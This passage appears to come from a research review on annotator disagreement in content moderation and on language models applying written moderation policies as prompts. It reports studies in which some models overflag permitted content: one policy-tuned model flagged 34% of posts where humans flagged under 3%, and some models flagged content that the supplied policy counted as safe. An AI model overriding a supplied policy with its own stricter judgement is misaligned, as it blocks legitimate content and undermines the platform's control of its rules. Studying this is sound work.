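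Detailed guidelines removed about three-quarters of the disagreement, while the short definition removed none. Workers given the short definition tended to disagree about the same tweets as workers who gave their own opinions. They probably fell back on their own views because the definition didn't explain what counts as abusive.

*Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) similarly reports that participants who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct were more likely to recommend banning a tweet, but didn't consistently agree more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions. In terms of the threshold model, a short definition can make annotators stricter without bringing their thresholds closer together.

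All three of Röttger's groups used the same two labels, so the number of labels can't explain the rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78. A team that gets poor agreement from a binary scheme should therefore check its guidelines before adding levels or categories. The number of labels may still affect agreement, but the experiment didn't vary it.

The effect may be smaller in other samples. The researchers chose only tweets on which three earlier annotators, working from a brief definition, had split two to one. Detailed guidelines have the most to add in such cases, because the brief definition had left them open. In the full prompts, only the group with detailed guidelines also had an instruction to disregard personal feelings, so some of the improvement may come from that sentence.

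### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

Detailed guidelines often break a rule down into features that an annotator can check. A computer can then work out the verdict from annotators' answers about the features alone. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that verdicts reached this way differ from those people give when asked whether the rule was broken.

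They wrote four rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments on a forum. Each rule prohibited anything with at least one of three features. For the forum, these were negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion, threats, and obscene language. For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions:

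- **Feature questions:** people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation.
- **Rule question:** people read the rule, said whether the image or comment broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

The two procedures are logically equivalent, but the feature questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothes and comments.

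The evidence is weakest for comments, the setting closest to content moderation. The researchers tested each item separately and found a statistically significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Their test could flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% result doesn't establish a difference for any particular comment. The average difference across all comments was still highly significant. The share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10% when people answering the feature questions were also told that the purpose was to judge whether a comment was respectful.

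Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation, because a wrong answer could harm someone. A wrong answer about a feature only misdescribes an image or a comment. In the threshold model, asking whether content breaks a rule would raise the threshold, so annotators would permit close cases.

Errors that add up across the feature questions may also contribute to the gap. If someone wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, independently, three feature questions will produce a false violation about 14% of the time. This can't easily explain the whole gap, because people also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they could see the rule.

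The researchers then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the answers to the rule question. Those trained on feature labels were less accurate and produced more false positives than those trained on rule labels. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, switching a small language model from feature labels to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

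This test treats the rule labels as correct, which favours the classifiers trained on them. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should establish the facts first or judge the violation directly. A platform may want the stricter verdicts, but it should choose them deliberately. Concrete questions seemed to help annotators agree in the MaNeCo and BingoGuard projects, and this experiment suggests that they can also make a policy stricter without any change to its text. A team can check for this by asking a second group for direct verdicts on a sample of the same posts.

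Röttger's team uses "descriptive" to mean asking for opinions, while Balagopalan's team uses it to mean asking about features. Balagopalan and colleagues classify both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive, arguing that neither asks directly whether a post violates a policy. That classification is debatable for the group with detailed guidelines, because those annotators had to decide whether each tweet met written criteria.

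### One codebook, different levels of agreement

Even detailed guidelines don't guarantee a particular level of agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, 36 trained native speakers applied a codebook based on Twitter's policy to 540,000 tweets, with three annotators for each language or country. They first labelled each tweet hateful, offensive or neutral. Two annotators then decided whether each hateful tweet was violent, meaning it contained a threat or an explicit call for physical harm.

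| Sample | Kappa: hateful, offensive or neutral | Kappa: violent or non-violent |
|---|---|---|
| All samples together | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Average of eight languages | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Average of four English-speaking countries | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| English-language sample | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| United States sample | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The two figures quoted earlier, 0.50 overall and 0.67 across languages, are limited evidence that violence is easier to recognise than hate, because the violence question covered only tweets that a majority had already labelled "hateful". Annotators had therefore already separated hate from mere offence. In the English-speaking countries, agreement was lower about violence than about hate. The earlier advice to ask concrete questions needs qualifying, since "Does it call for violence?" was the harder question for some annotators.

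The English-language and United States samples used the same codebook and language, so the written policy can't explain why kappa for the three-way question was 0.42 in one and 0.64 in the other. The difference must come from the tweets, the annotators, or how well the annotators understood those particular tweets. Each sample had only three annotators, so one unusual annotator could account for much of it.

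Differences in how common a category is also complicate the comparison. Annotators agreed on whether a tweet was a scam more than 97% of the time, yet kappa averaged 0.25 across the languages. Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of the random language samples, whereas half of Röttger's tweets had a majority "hateful" label from earlier annotators. We therefore can't tell which project had the clearer guidelines from a kappa of 0.50 in one and 0.78 in the other.

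The Twitter study's first author reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful. This makes the final labels more consistent, but they also depend heavily on one person's reading of the policy.

### Working out an annotator's rules from the labels

When annotators disagree, a team could ask them to explain their choices. Explanations take time, though, and people don't always know why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels, using what they call Annotator Policy Models:

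1. A language model lists words and phrases relevant to safety in a set of texts. The researchers merge similar ones into a shared list of concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition". For their main dataset, this produced 483 concepts.
2. Another model marks which concepts occur in each text, on average about ten.
3. For each annotator, an algorithm finds a short set of rules that reproduces the labels as well as possible. A rule might classify a text as unsafe if it mentions weaponry, or if it mentions both drugs and ways of taking them. Anything that matches no rule counts as safe.
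4. The researchers compare the rules for two annotators. A rule that appears in only one set may explain why they disagree.

The researchers looked for mistakes about the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. To find differences in values, they fitted rules to the majority labels of demographic groups in DICES. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject. Millennial annotators tended to consider this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

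But the team also gave changing the subject as an example of an ambiguous policy, so the two groups may hold different values or may just have interpreted it differently. In either case, a clearer policy would probably make their labels agree.

Oesterling and colleagues also measured disagreement between five language models on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers with safety labels. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the answers in the category covering drugs and weapons. The prompt asked only for "safe" or "unsafe", so the models had no policy to apply. Like the low agreement among Röttger's opinion group, their disagreement therefore reflects differences between labelers who have no rule to follow, rather than ambiguity in a written policy.

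The researchers validated their method in three ways:

- **Predicting labels.** On new BeaverTails texts, the inferred rules matched the model annotators' labels 71% to 83% of the time, although the abstract reports more than 80%.
- **Recovering known differences.** The researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed the difference.
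- **Predicting the effect of edits.** A language model edited unsafe texts to remove the features that the rules had identified. The rules and the annotators agreed on the new label in a majority of cases, but some edits merely added a note that the text was fictional.

The rules fitted to each annotator differ from that annotator's labels on 17% to 29% of texts, which is about as often as, or more often than, two of the model annotators disagree with each other. A small difference between two sets of rules may therefore come from the fitting rather than the annotators. The second test involved a much larger difference, since each copy of GPT-4o ignored an entire topic.

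The method can suggest which part of a policy to examine, but Oesterling and colleagues have not yet tested whether changing that part improves agreement. They name that test as a next step.

### Can statistics divide up the disagreement?

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a more general way to separate the sources of variation. In their model, the label that annotator i gives item j on occasion t depends on:

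- μⱼ, the shared interpretation of the item
- δᵢⱼ, the annotator's own stable departure from that interpretation
- βⱼ, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everyone
- ρᵢ, the annotator's general tendencies, such as strictness
- σᵢⱼₜ, temporary influences such as tiredness or distraction

The Measuring Hate Speech project's correction for strictness corresponds to ρ. The additional term δ can represent an annotator who is strict about insults to one group and lenient about insults to another.

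Chew and colleagues tested the approach on a different task, in which four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another for 500 pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, the annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. The researchers estimated how much of the variation came from each source under three definitions of disagreement. Larger numbers mean more variation, but they can only be compared within a row.

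| What counts as disagreement | Variation between items | Variation between people |
|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Annotators later reject their own label | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| A judge rejects someone's label | 0.94 | 1.16 between judges; 0.02 between labellers; 0.23 between particular pairs |

Items matter most in the first row and annotators in the second, so the share of disagreement that comes from the annotators varies even when the annotators and sentences are the same.

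Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits individual interpretations better than a single shared truth, but their evidence is mixed. Their own criterion requires the variation between labellers and between particular pairs to be much larger than the variation between items, but in the third row it is smaller. Their conclusion also relies heavily on differences in how readily only four judges accepted other people's labels. They acknowledge that two people may also agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

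Research on annotators' backgrounds has a similar problem. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, found that age and personality were related to how 170 people judged hate speech. But their survey used one hateful post and one neutral post, so it can't distinguish people who are strict in general from people who reacted strongly to the hateful one. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that such reactions matter, attributing much of the variation in labels to how individual annotators react to particular items, more than to annotators' characteristics or the items alone.

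The statistical model has no term for the policy, which is its main limitation for someone writing one. Suppose one annotator always treats "Dana is the worst baker in town" as an insult and another always treats it as criticism of her work. The model would attribute this disagreement to δ, a stable difference between the two people, even though one sentence in the policy about criticism of someone's work could resolve it. If the policy's wording confused everyone equally, the model would attribute the effect to β, the difficulty of the item. The share of variation attributed to annotators can therefore include disagreement that a better policy would prevent.

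### Should disagreement be removed, kept or used to repair the policy?

The main argument for removing disagreement is that a platform has to make one decision about each post, and its users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Röttger and colleagues add that detailed guidelines make the chosen standard visible, so people can challenge it. A majority vote also produces one label per post, but it leaves the standard unwritten, and the next group of annotators may split over the same kind of post.

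Voting can also hide a consistent minority view. Sang and Stanton argue that minority labels contain useful information about how people judge hate speech. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found rules for most demographic groups that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A classifier trained only on the majority label would not learn that these groups objected.

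A dataset can instead keep the distribution of labels, so that a classifier learns, for example, that 30% of people would flag a post. Chew and colleagues recommend this when annotators have their own stable interpretations. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which models that learned each annotator's labels separately predicted even the single combined label better.

A useful distribution requires many annotators, however. If 30% of people would flag a post, three annotators will all leave it unflagged about a third of the time, and a majority will flag it about a fifth of the time. Even with 20 annotators, the standard error of the estimate is about 10 percentage points. Collecting this many opinions is expensive. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that asked 641 people about only 15 posts. A distribution also combines sincere objections with careless mistakes, and the platform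 still has to decide what share of objections justifies removing a post.

The third option is to use disagreement to find and rewrite unclear rules. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes research that measures a rule's ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of interpreters. If a share p of the panel says that a case complies with the rule, the entropy is

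H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when the panel splits evenly, about 0.47 when nine out of ten agree, and 0 when everyone agrees.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used this measure to revise five rules, with language models as the interpreters. Small edits reduced the entropy to nearly zero for all five, and the improvement extended to cases not used in the editing. But one edit changed what the rule required. The original prohibited a chatbot from promoting or condoning certain content, while the revision required it to discourage and oppose that content, so a neutral reply would satisfy the original but break the revision. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, so a team should test a revised rule on neutral cases like this as well as ask people to compare the wording.

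Rules can also conflict with each other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) used one program to revise a set of rules and another to search for cases that remained ambiguous. Both resulting rule sets stated which rules take priority and added exemptions. With these two sets, a model's verdicts changed from inconsistent to consistent in 17.8% and 21.4% of all new test cases, and from consistent to inconsistent in 4.0%. These figures measure whether one model's judgments are consistent with each other, so they don't show that people would agree more.

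Some disagreement may remain however the policy is revised. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* cites a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people still disagreed about whether one sentence followed from another, even after the researchers collected more judgments and gave them more context. But adding judgments and context is not the same as clarifying a rule, and Röttger's experiment suggests that detailed rules can settle many disputes that a brief definition leaves open.

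When the goal is to enforce a written policy, the best first response to disagreement is to repair the policy, provided that someone with authority over it approves the change. Teams should still store each annotator's label, because a majority label can't show which rules need attention. Keeping the full distribution of labels makes more sense than repair when the goal is to measure opinion, for instance when a platform wants to know which groups of users find a permitted joke offensive.

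A team can estimate how much a policy revision helped by repeating Röttger's design on its own contested posts. It would randomly assign new annotators to the old or revised policy and compare how often they disagree. The old-policy group is necessary because posts chosen for their disagreement will usually show less of it the second time, even if the policy stays the same. If pairs of annotators disagree on 25% of the posts under the old policy and 10% under the new one, the revision reduced disagreement by 15 percentage points. The remaining 10 could come from mistakes, personal views or gaps that the revision missed.

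## What changes when the policy text itself is the prompt?

Unlike a human annotator, a language model can apply the old and new versions of a policy to the same posts without remembering the first. Several teams have used this to test how closely models follow a written policy. Some models changed their verdicts when researchers only moved a clause, and others didn't change them even when a rule was reversed. Almost all of these experiments kept the permitted answers fixed, so they are better evidence about a policy's wording and content than about its category structure.

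### The same categories in different words

Palla and colleagues worked with moderators at a large music platform to assign exactly one category to each of 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. The published results cover six categories: "not violating", harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content and jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's restrictions). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received the name and description of each category and had to choose one.

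The team compared the original descriptions with five rewritten versions:

- **Punctuated:** the same words with altered punctuation
- **Structured:** sections and bullet points
- **Concise:** shorter phrasing
- **Verbose:** longer, more elaborate phrasing
- **Annotator-friendly:** plain language for human readers

Accuracy was highest with the structured version of the policy and lowest with the verbose one. The punctuated and concise versions had nearly the same average accuracy over five runs (78.90% and 78.97%), but their accuracy differed within individual categories. Palla and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity, meaning that two systems with similar overall accuracy decide particular cases differently.

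Suppose a test has 100 hateful requests and 100 sexual ones. With one prompt, a classifier labels 90 of the hateful and 70 of the sexual requests correctly. With another, it labels 70 of the hateful and 90 of the sexual requests correctly. Its accuracy is 80% with either prompt, but its labels differ on at least 40 requests, and it mislabels three times as many hateful requests with the second prompt. Overall accuracy alone would give a developer no reason to prefer either prompt.

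Changing the file format from plain text to XML, YAML or JSON also affected accuracy. Larger models were less sensitive to style, but it still affected them. Among the most capable models in the study, the structured and annotator-friendly versions had almost the same average accuracy, but the annotator-friendly version was about five points better on hate.

Some of these differences may come from changes to the rule. The original hate policy covers characteristics "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", while the annotator-friendly version covers "other similar traits", which is vaguer and possibly broader.

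The category structure may also have contributed. Scores for "not violating" and self-harm were fairly stable across the versions, while those for jailbreak, harm and illegal goods moved the most. Each request could have only one label, but a jailbreak is a way of asking, and someone can use one to ask for harmful content. When both labels fit, a small change in wording could make the model switch between them. The team didn't test this explanation, but allowing two labels per request would show whether the sensitivity goes away.

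### Adding detail

Palla and colleagues also wrote five versions of each policy, from a single line to a full guideline. Average accuracy rose as the policies became more detailed, but accuracy in individual categories rose at some steps and fell at others. Some of this unevenness may reflect which rule a version omitted rather than how detailed it was, because longer versions didn't always keep everything in the shorter ones. For hate, one short version mentions slurs, two longer ones leave them out, and the fullest includes them again. The verbose style, which stated roughly the same rules in more words, had performed worst, so the benefit seems to come from added information rather than length.

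Majumdar and colleagues asked the same question with newer models and Bluesky's policy. Every prompt contained the same 11 labels and their definitions (242 words). Some added the principles behind the policy (1,574 words), some added detailed rules and exceptions (1,198 words), and some added both. With definitions alone, the models flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

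Each model nevertheless gave the same answer to 95% or 96% of posts whichever prompt it received. Both results can hold because violations are rare. Suppose 24 of 1,000 posts are violations, and a model catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 44 other posts. Its F1 is 0.38. If a list of exceptions removes 22 of the false positives, F1 rises to 0.52, although only 2.2% of the answers change.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the random sample contained only about two dozen violations, judging by the published recall figures. The researchers also took the detailed rules from Hive, an outside service that automatically assigns some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky's own rules for human moderators aren't public.

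The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about as well with examples of past decisions as with written rules. Its F1 was 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with ten typical examples of each label. But the examples included images, which made them slower to process. Gemma 4, a model with public weights, handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy and 10 with the examples.

### Several policies in one prompt

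A platform usually has more than one policy, and a post can break several of them. OpenAI tested this with gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI put several policies in the prompt at once and counted an item as correct only if the model gave the right answer under every one. The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), along with F1 scores on two public test sets. Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal model of the same kind.

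| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI Moderation | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the policy training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the policy training | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

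The 83% and 46% accuracy figures measure different things, so they don't show that accuracy falls by that much when a model has to apply several policies. The lower figure is a joint score, which counts an item as correct only if the model gets every policy right. A model that is 90% accurate on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right on about 48% of items (0.9⁷). OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used. If errors are independent, a joint score of 46.3% would mean about 77% accuracy per policy with three policies, 90% with seven and 96% with twenty.

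Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The 90% model would get 90% of items completely right if all its mistakes fell on the same items, but only 30% if no two mistakes fell on the same item. F1 also excludes harmless content that was correctly cleared, whereas the joint score counts it as correct. The tests used different content and policies as well.

Comparisons between models in the same column are more informative. Training the larger model to follow policies raised its joint score by 13.8 points, but its F1 on OpenAI Moderation by only 2.5. With seven independent policies, that joint improvement would correspond to a rise from about 85% to 90% on each. The joint score magnifies small differences, which helps rank models but exaggerates how often they misapply any one policy.

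As with the PKU-SafeRLHF model, how much the joint score matters depends on whether the platform treats different violations differently.

OpenAI didn't publish results for the same items with one policy per prompt, so we can't tell from its figures whether combining policies causes errors or whether the joint score is low only because the model has more chances to be wrong. Separate prompts would use more computing power, and OpenAI says safety reasoning has already taken up to 16% of the total in some launches.

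OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform models that read the policy, but it gives no figures. It suggests training such a classifier for more complex risks. The policy-reading models learned from labels too. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments under written policies, aiming to teach it to apply policies in general.

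That skill doesn't always carry over to a new platform. Shieldstral, a 2026 model built on one of Mistral's, was also trained to follow whatever policy a developer supplies. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of random posts, compared with 10% for the Mistral model without that training. Human annotators judged fewer than 3% of the posts unsafe.

### Does a change of wording change the verdict?

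A model that follows a policy should change its verdicts when the rule changes and keep them when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements. Their models judged records of AI agents carrying out tasks, and answered "safe" or "unsafe" under a six-point policy on matters such as fraud and sharing users' data. The researchers changed the policy in four ways:

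- **Equivalent rewrites** changed the grammar, substituted synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the rule, including its scope, exceptions and default verdict.
- **Near-equivalent rewrites** softened "must not" to "should avoid", or described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour.
- **Irrelevant notes** added details such as a version number.
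- **A strict and a lenient version** covered the same six points, but the strict one told the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt and the lenient one to lean towards "safe".

Models sometimes give different answers to an identical prompt, so the researchers ran the original policy three times and subtracted this background rate:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun

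| Model | Change on a rerun | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Change from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked highly sensitive to wording, but most of its verdict changes were random. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, changed no more verdicts after a rewrite than on a rerun. Moving the exceptions was the most harmful rewrite for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. In the example harassment rule, this would mean putting "You may quote abuse in order to condemn it" before the ban on insults.

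The models that Weng and colleagues tested clearly responded to the content of the policy. For every model, switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, even after subtracting the rerun rate. Nearly all the verdicts that changed with the switch went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. These results contradict the paper's claim that models respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

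The effects of cosmetic changes are still large enough to matter in close comparisons, and they are hard to predict. Irrelevant notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller models to the most sensitive, so developers need to test the policy they intend to use.

### Clear and ambiguous cases

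One of the two datasets, ASSEBench, has a strict and a lenient human label for every item. Weng and colleagues call an item clear if the two labels match and ambiguous if they differ. If cosmetic changes affected only close cases, ambiguous items should have flipped much more often than clear ones.

| Model | Excess flips after equivalent rewrites: clear | Ambiguous | Change from strict to lenient: clear | Ambiguous |
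|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Clear items flipped almost as often as ambiguous ones, so a team that checks only borderline content after rewording a policy would miss many of the flips. Gemini's figures for rewrites are high because they include unreadable answers as flips. Without those answers, its figure for clear items is 6.5%.

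The researchers also report that 18% to 43% of flips, depending on the model, were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear items after an equivalent rewrite. These percentages overstate the problem. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, two-thirds of the ASSEBench items were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent, so about 40% of flips would count as unreasonable if they were spread evenly across items and rewrites. The percentages also include random changes. For GPT-5.6-sol, 31% of flips counted as unreasonable, although the model had no excess flips.

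The last two columns suggest that the models changed too many verdicts under the lenient policy, a result the paper treats as a success. People gave clear items the same label under both standards, yet the models changed their verdicts on 30% to 68% of these items when the policy became lenient. In the threshold model, relaxing a policy should change the verdict only for items between the old and new thresholds. The models may have taken the lenient wording as a general instruction to answer "safe". However, the researchers wrote their own strict and lenient policies, which may have differed more than the standards the human annotators used.

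### When the policy contradicts the model's training

Language models have already learned the concept of leniency. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) instead tests policies that conflict with what models have learned about harm. The study ran 13 models released between 2024 and early 2026, including three built for moderation, on user prompts and chatbot responses. Its standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, and violence and hate. Under this policy, neutral information about most of these subjects is safe, while content that promotes the harm is unsafe.

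Removing this policy from the prompt barely changed accuracy. The models had evidently already learned a definition of harm close to the written one, so high accuracy under a conventional policy is weak evidence that a model is using the policy text.

The researchers then changed the policy in two ways. Version A counted all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Version B counted any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, even a request for help resources. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models needed to change more than 15% of their verdicts to be correct, but they changed about 5% on average.

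When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most of the models were more than 95% accurate on texts about sport and other harmless subjects. Some made more errors under the same policy when the content was harmful, which the policy counts as safe. The Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of this content.

Two differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to conflict with the strict-to-lenient test, in which 32% to 71% of verdicts changed. Weng and colleagues changed a general instruction about doubtful cases, whereas Alloula and colleagues reversed particular judgments about harm. Weng and colleagues also counted changes in the expected direction without checking each against a human label, so some of the responsiveness they measured may have been overreaction.

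Giving a model information it lacks is easier than getting it to apply a rule it tends not to follow. On 194 English prompts containing recent slang or events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by an average of 0.06. Explaining regional terms, which most of the models probably already knew, did not consistently help. A glossary of new coded insults may therefore improve a policy prompt more than a definition of "insult" would.

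Models that specialise in one list of harms are especially hard to adapt to another policy. On Majumdar and colleagues' random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, reached 0.44 with the same policy. *Policy Over Purpose*, which examined how moderation systems treat slurs that a community has reclaimed, found that only systems with the policy in the prompt could be steered. Even in those systems, explicit definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions. A model that cites the right rule may therefore have reached the same decision it would have reached without that rule.

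### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers

Alloula and colleagues suspected that the word "unsafe" triggers what models learned in training. They rewrote the task as a choice between category 1 and category 2, without mentioning safety. On the multilingual prompts, the models then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new policies. The next table gives balanced accuracy, where 50% is chance.

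| Test set | Version A: safe/unsafe | Version A: 1/2 | Version B: safe/unsafe | Version B: 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual prompts with responses | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Recent slang and events, prompts | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Recent slang and events, with responses | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench, responses | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

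Accuracy rose in eight of the ten comparisons, once by more than ten points, but in another it fell by 19 points, to chance level. Changing more verdicts doesn't always improve accuracy, so a developer should check numbered labels against a sample labelled under the new policy before using them.

The two prompts differed in structure as well as label names. The safe-or-unsafe prompt describes low and high severity for each subject and separately classifies high severity as unsafe. The numbered prompt directly lists what belongs in category 1 and category 2 for each subject. That removes a step of reasoning and organises the policy more clearly, which also helped in the Spotify experiment. Three other rewordings barely affected accuracy, but they kept the original labels and answer format. Testing the numbered layout with the words "safe" and "unsafe" would separate the effect of the layout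 from that of the labels.

### Which of these findings concern category structure?

| Experiment | What changed | Permitted answers | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palla and colleagues: styles and formats | Wording and layout | Same categories, one choice | Wording |
| Palla and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues: added detail | Rules, exceptions and reasons | Same categories | Content of the policy |
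| OpenAI: several policies | Only the model | An answer for every policy | Scoring of a multi-category task |
| Weng and colleagues: equivalent rewrites | Wording | Safe, unsafe | Wording |
| Weng and colleagues: strict and lenient | Threshold | Safe, unsafe | Content of the policy |
| Alloula and colleagues: versions A and B | Which content is forbidden | Safe, unsafe | Content of the policy |
| Alloula and colleagues: numbered labels | Label names and layout | Two labels in both cases | Partly category structure |

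Only the last experiment changed the permitted answers, and it still allowed two. The strictness instructions in FlexBench also changed a threshold without changing the labels. The best evidence about structure in prompts is still the comparison between asking about hate speech and offensive language together and asking about each separately. The effects varied from model to model.

A direct test would keep the policy text fixed and ask a model for a yes or no, a severity level, or a list of categories. The developer would convert all the answers to the same set of final actions, such as removing the post or leaving it up, and compare the errors. The test should also include reruns and a few rewrites of the policy that keep its meaning. If switching from two labels to five changes 6% of the final actions, and rewording the policy changes 5%, the new structure probably has little effect of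 its own.

### Can a community hand its rules to a model?

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue, without an experiment of their own, that even a model that applied every rule correctly might be a poor moderator for a self-governing community. Part of their argument is technical: a moderation prompt is only one layer of instructions, and models should give priority to those of the company that developed them. A forum's rule is therefore a request that higher-priority instructions may override.

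Volunteer moderators learn what their rules mean by applying them, arguing over hard cases and hearing appeals, and they revise the rules as a result. Neumann and colleagues argue that a community loses this knowledge if a model interprets the rules instead. Moderators may also keep the prompt secret to make evasion harder, and then members can't read the rules that govern them. A model can't take responsibility for a decision, so the researchers would let it assist people but not replace them.

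They also fear that communities will rewrite their rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues similarly worry that platforms might reduce complicated social questions to binary judgments because models process simple rules more easily. If this happened, using policies as prompts would change their category structure. Neither team offers evidence that it has happened.

The main reply is that prompts are easier to correct. OpenAI argued in 2025 that Safety Reasoner lets it change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a product under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. Neumann and colleagues accept that editing a prompt is quick, but point out that writing, evaluating and trialling it takes time. A new classifier also needs evaluation, on top of thousands of relabelled training examples, so a prompt should still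 be faster to change if the model follows the new text. The experiments with reversed rules show why a team can't assume it will.

Speed doesn't resolve the objection about who decides. It helps OpenAI, which writes and enforces its own policy, more than it helps members of a forum whose moderators edit a hidden prompt. A forum could publish the prompt and a record of every change, which Palla and colleagues recommend for accountability, and have people hear appeals. Members could then challenge a rule more easily than a classifier's weights, though people trying to evade the rule could read it too. Moderators might still lose their feel for the rules. A forum could test this by having them label a set of contested posts before adopting the model and a similar set a year later.

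## Why do boundary cases between allowed and forbidden content go wrong?

Moderators often have to distinguish between posts that use the same words for different purposes. A news report about an attack and a message praising it may both mention a gunman, a market and four victims. The threshold model doesn't fit these cases, because neither post is a milder version of the other. A classifier that relies mainly on vocabulary will give both about the same score, so a strict cut-off removes the news report along with the praise, and a loose one leaves both up. Adding a middle label wouldn't separate them, because both posts would receive it.

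Harassment has a similar border, since the example rule lets people quote abuse in order to condemn it. Suppose three people quote the same insult:

- "'Dana is a filthy pig. Go and tell her.' Someone wrote this about my neighbour. Leave her alone."
- "'Dana is a filthy pig. Go and tell her.' Couldn't have put it better."
- "'Dana is a filthy pig. Go and tell her.' The things people write!"

The neighbour condemns the insult and the fan endorses it. The onlooker could be doing either.

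### Hart's settled core and uncertain edge

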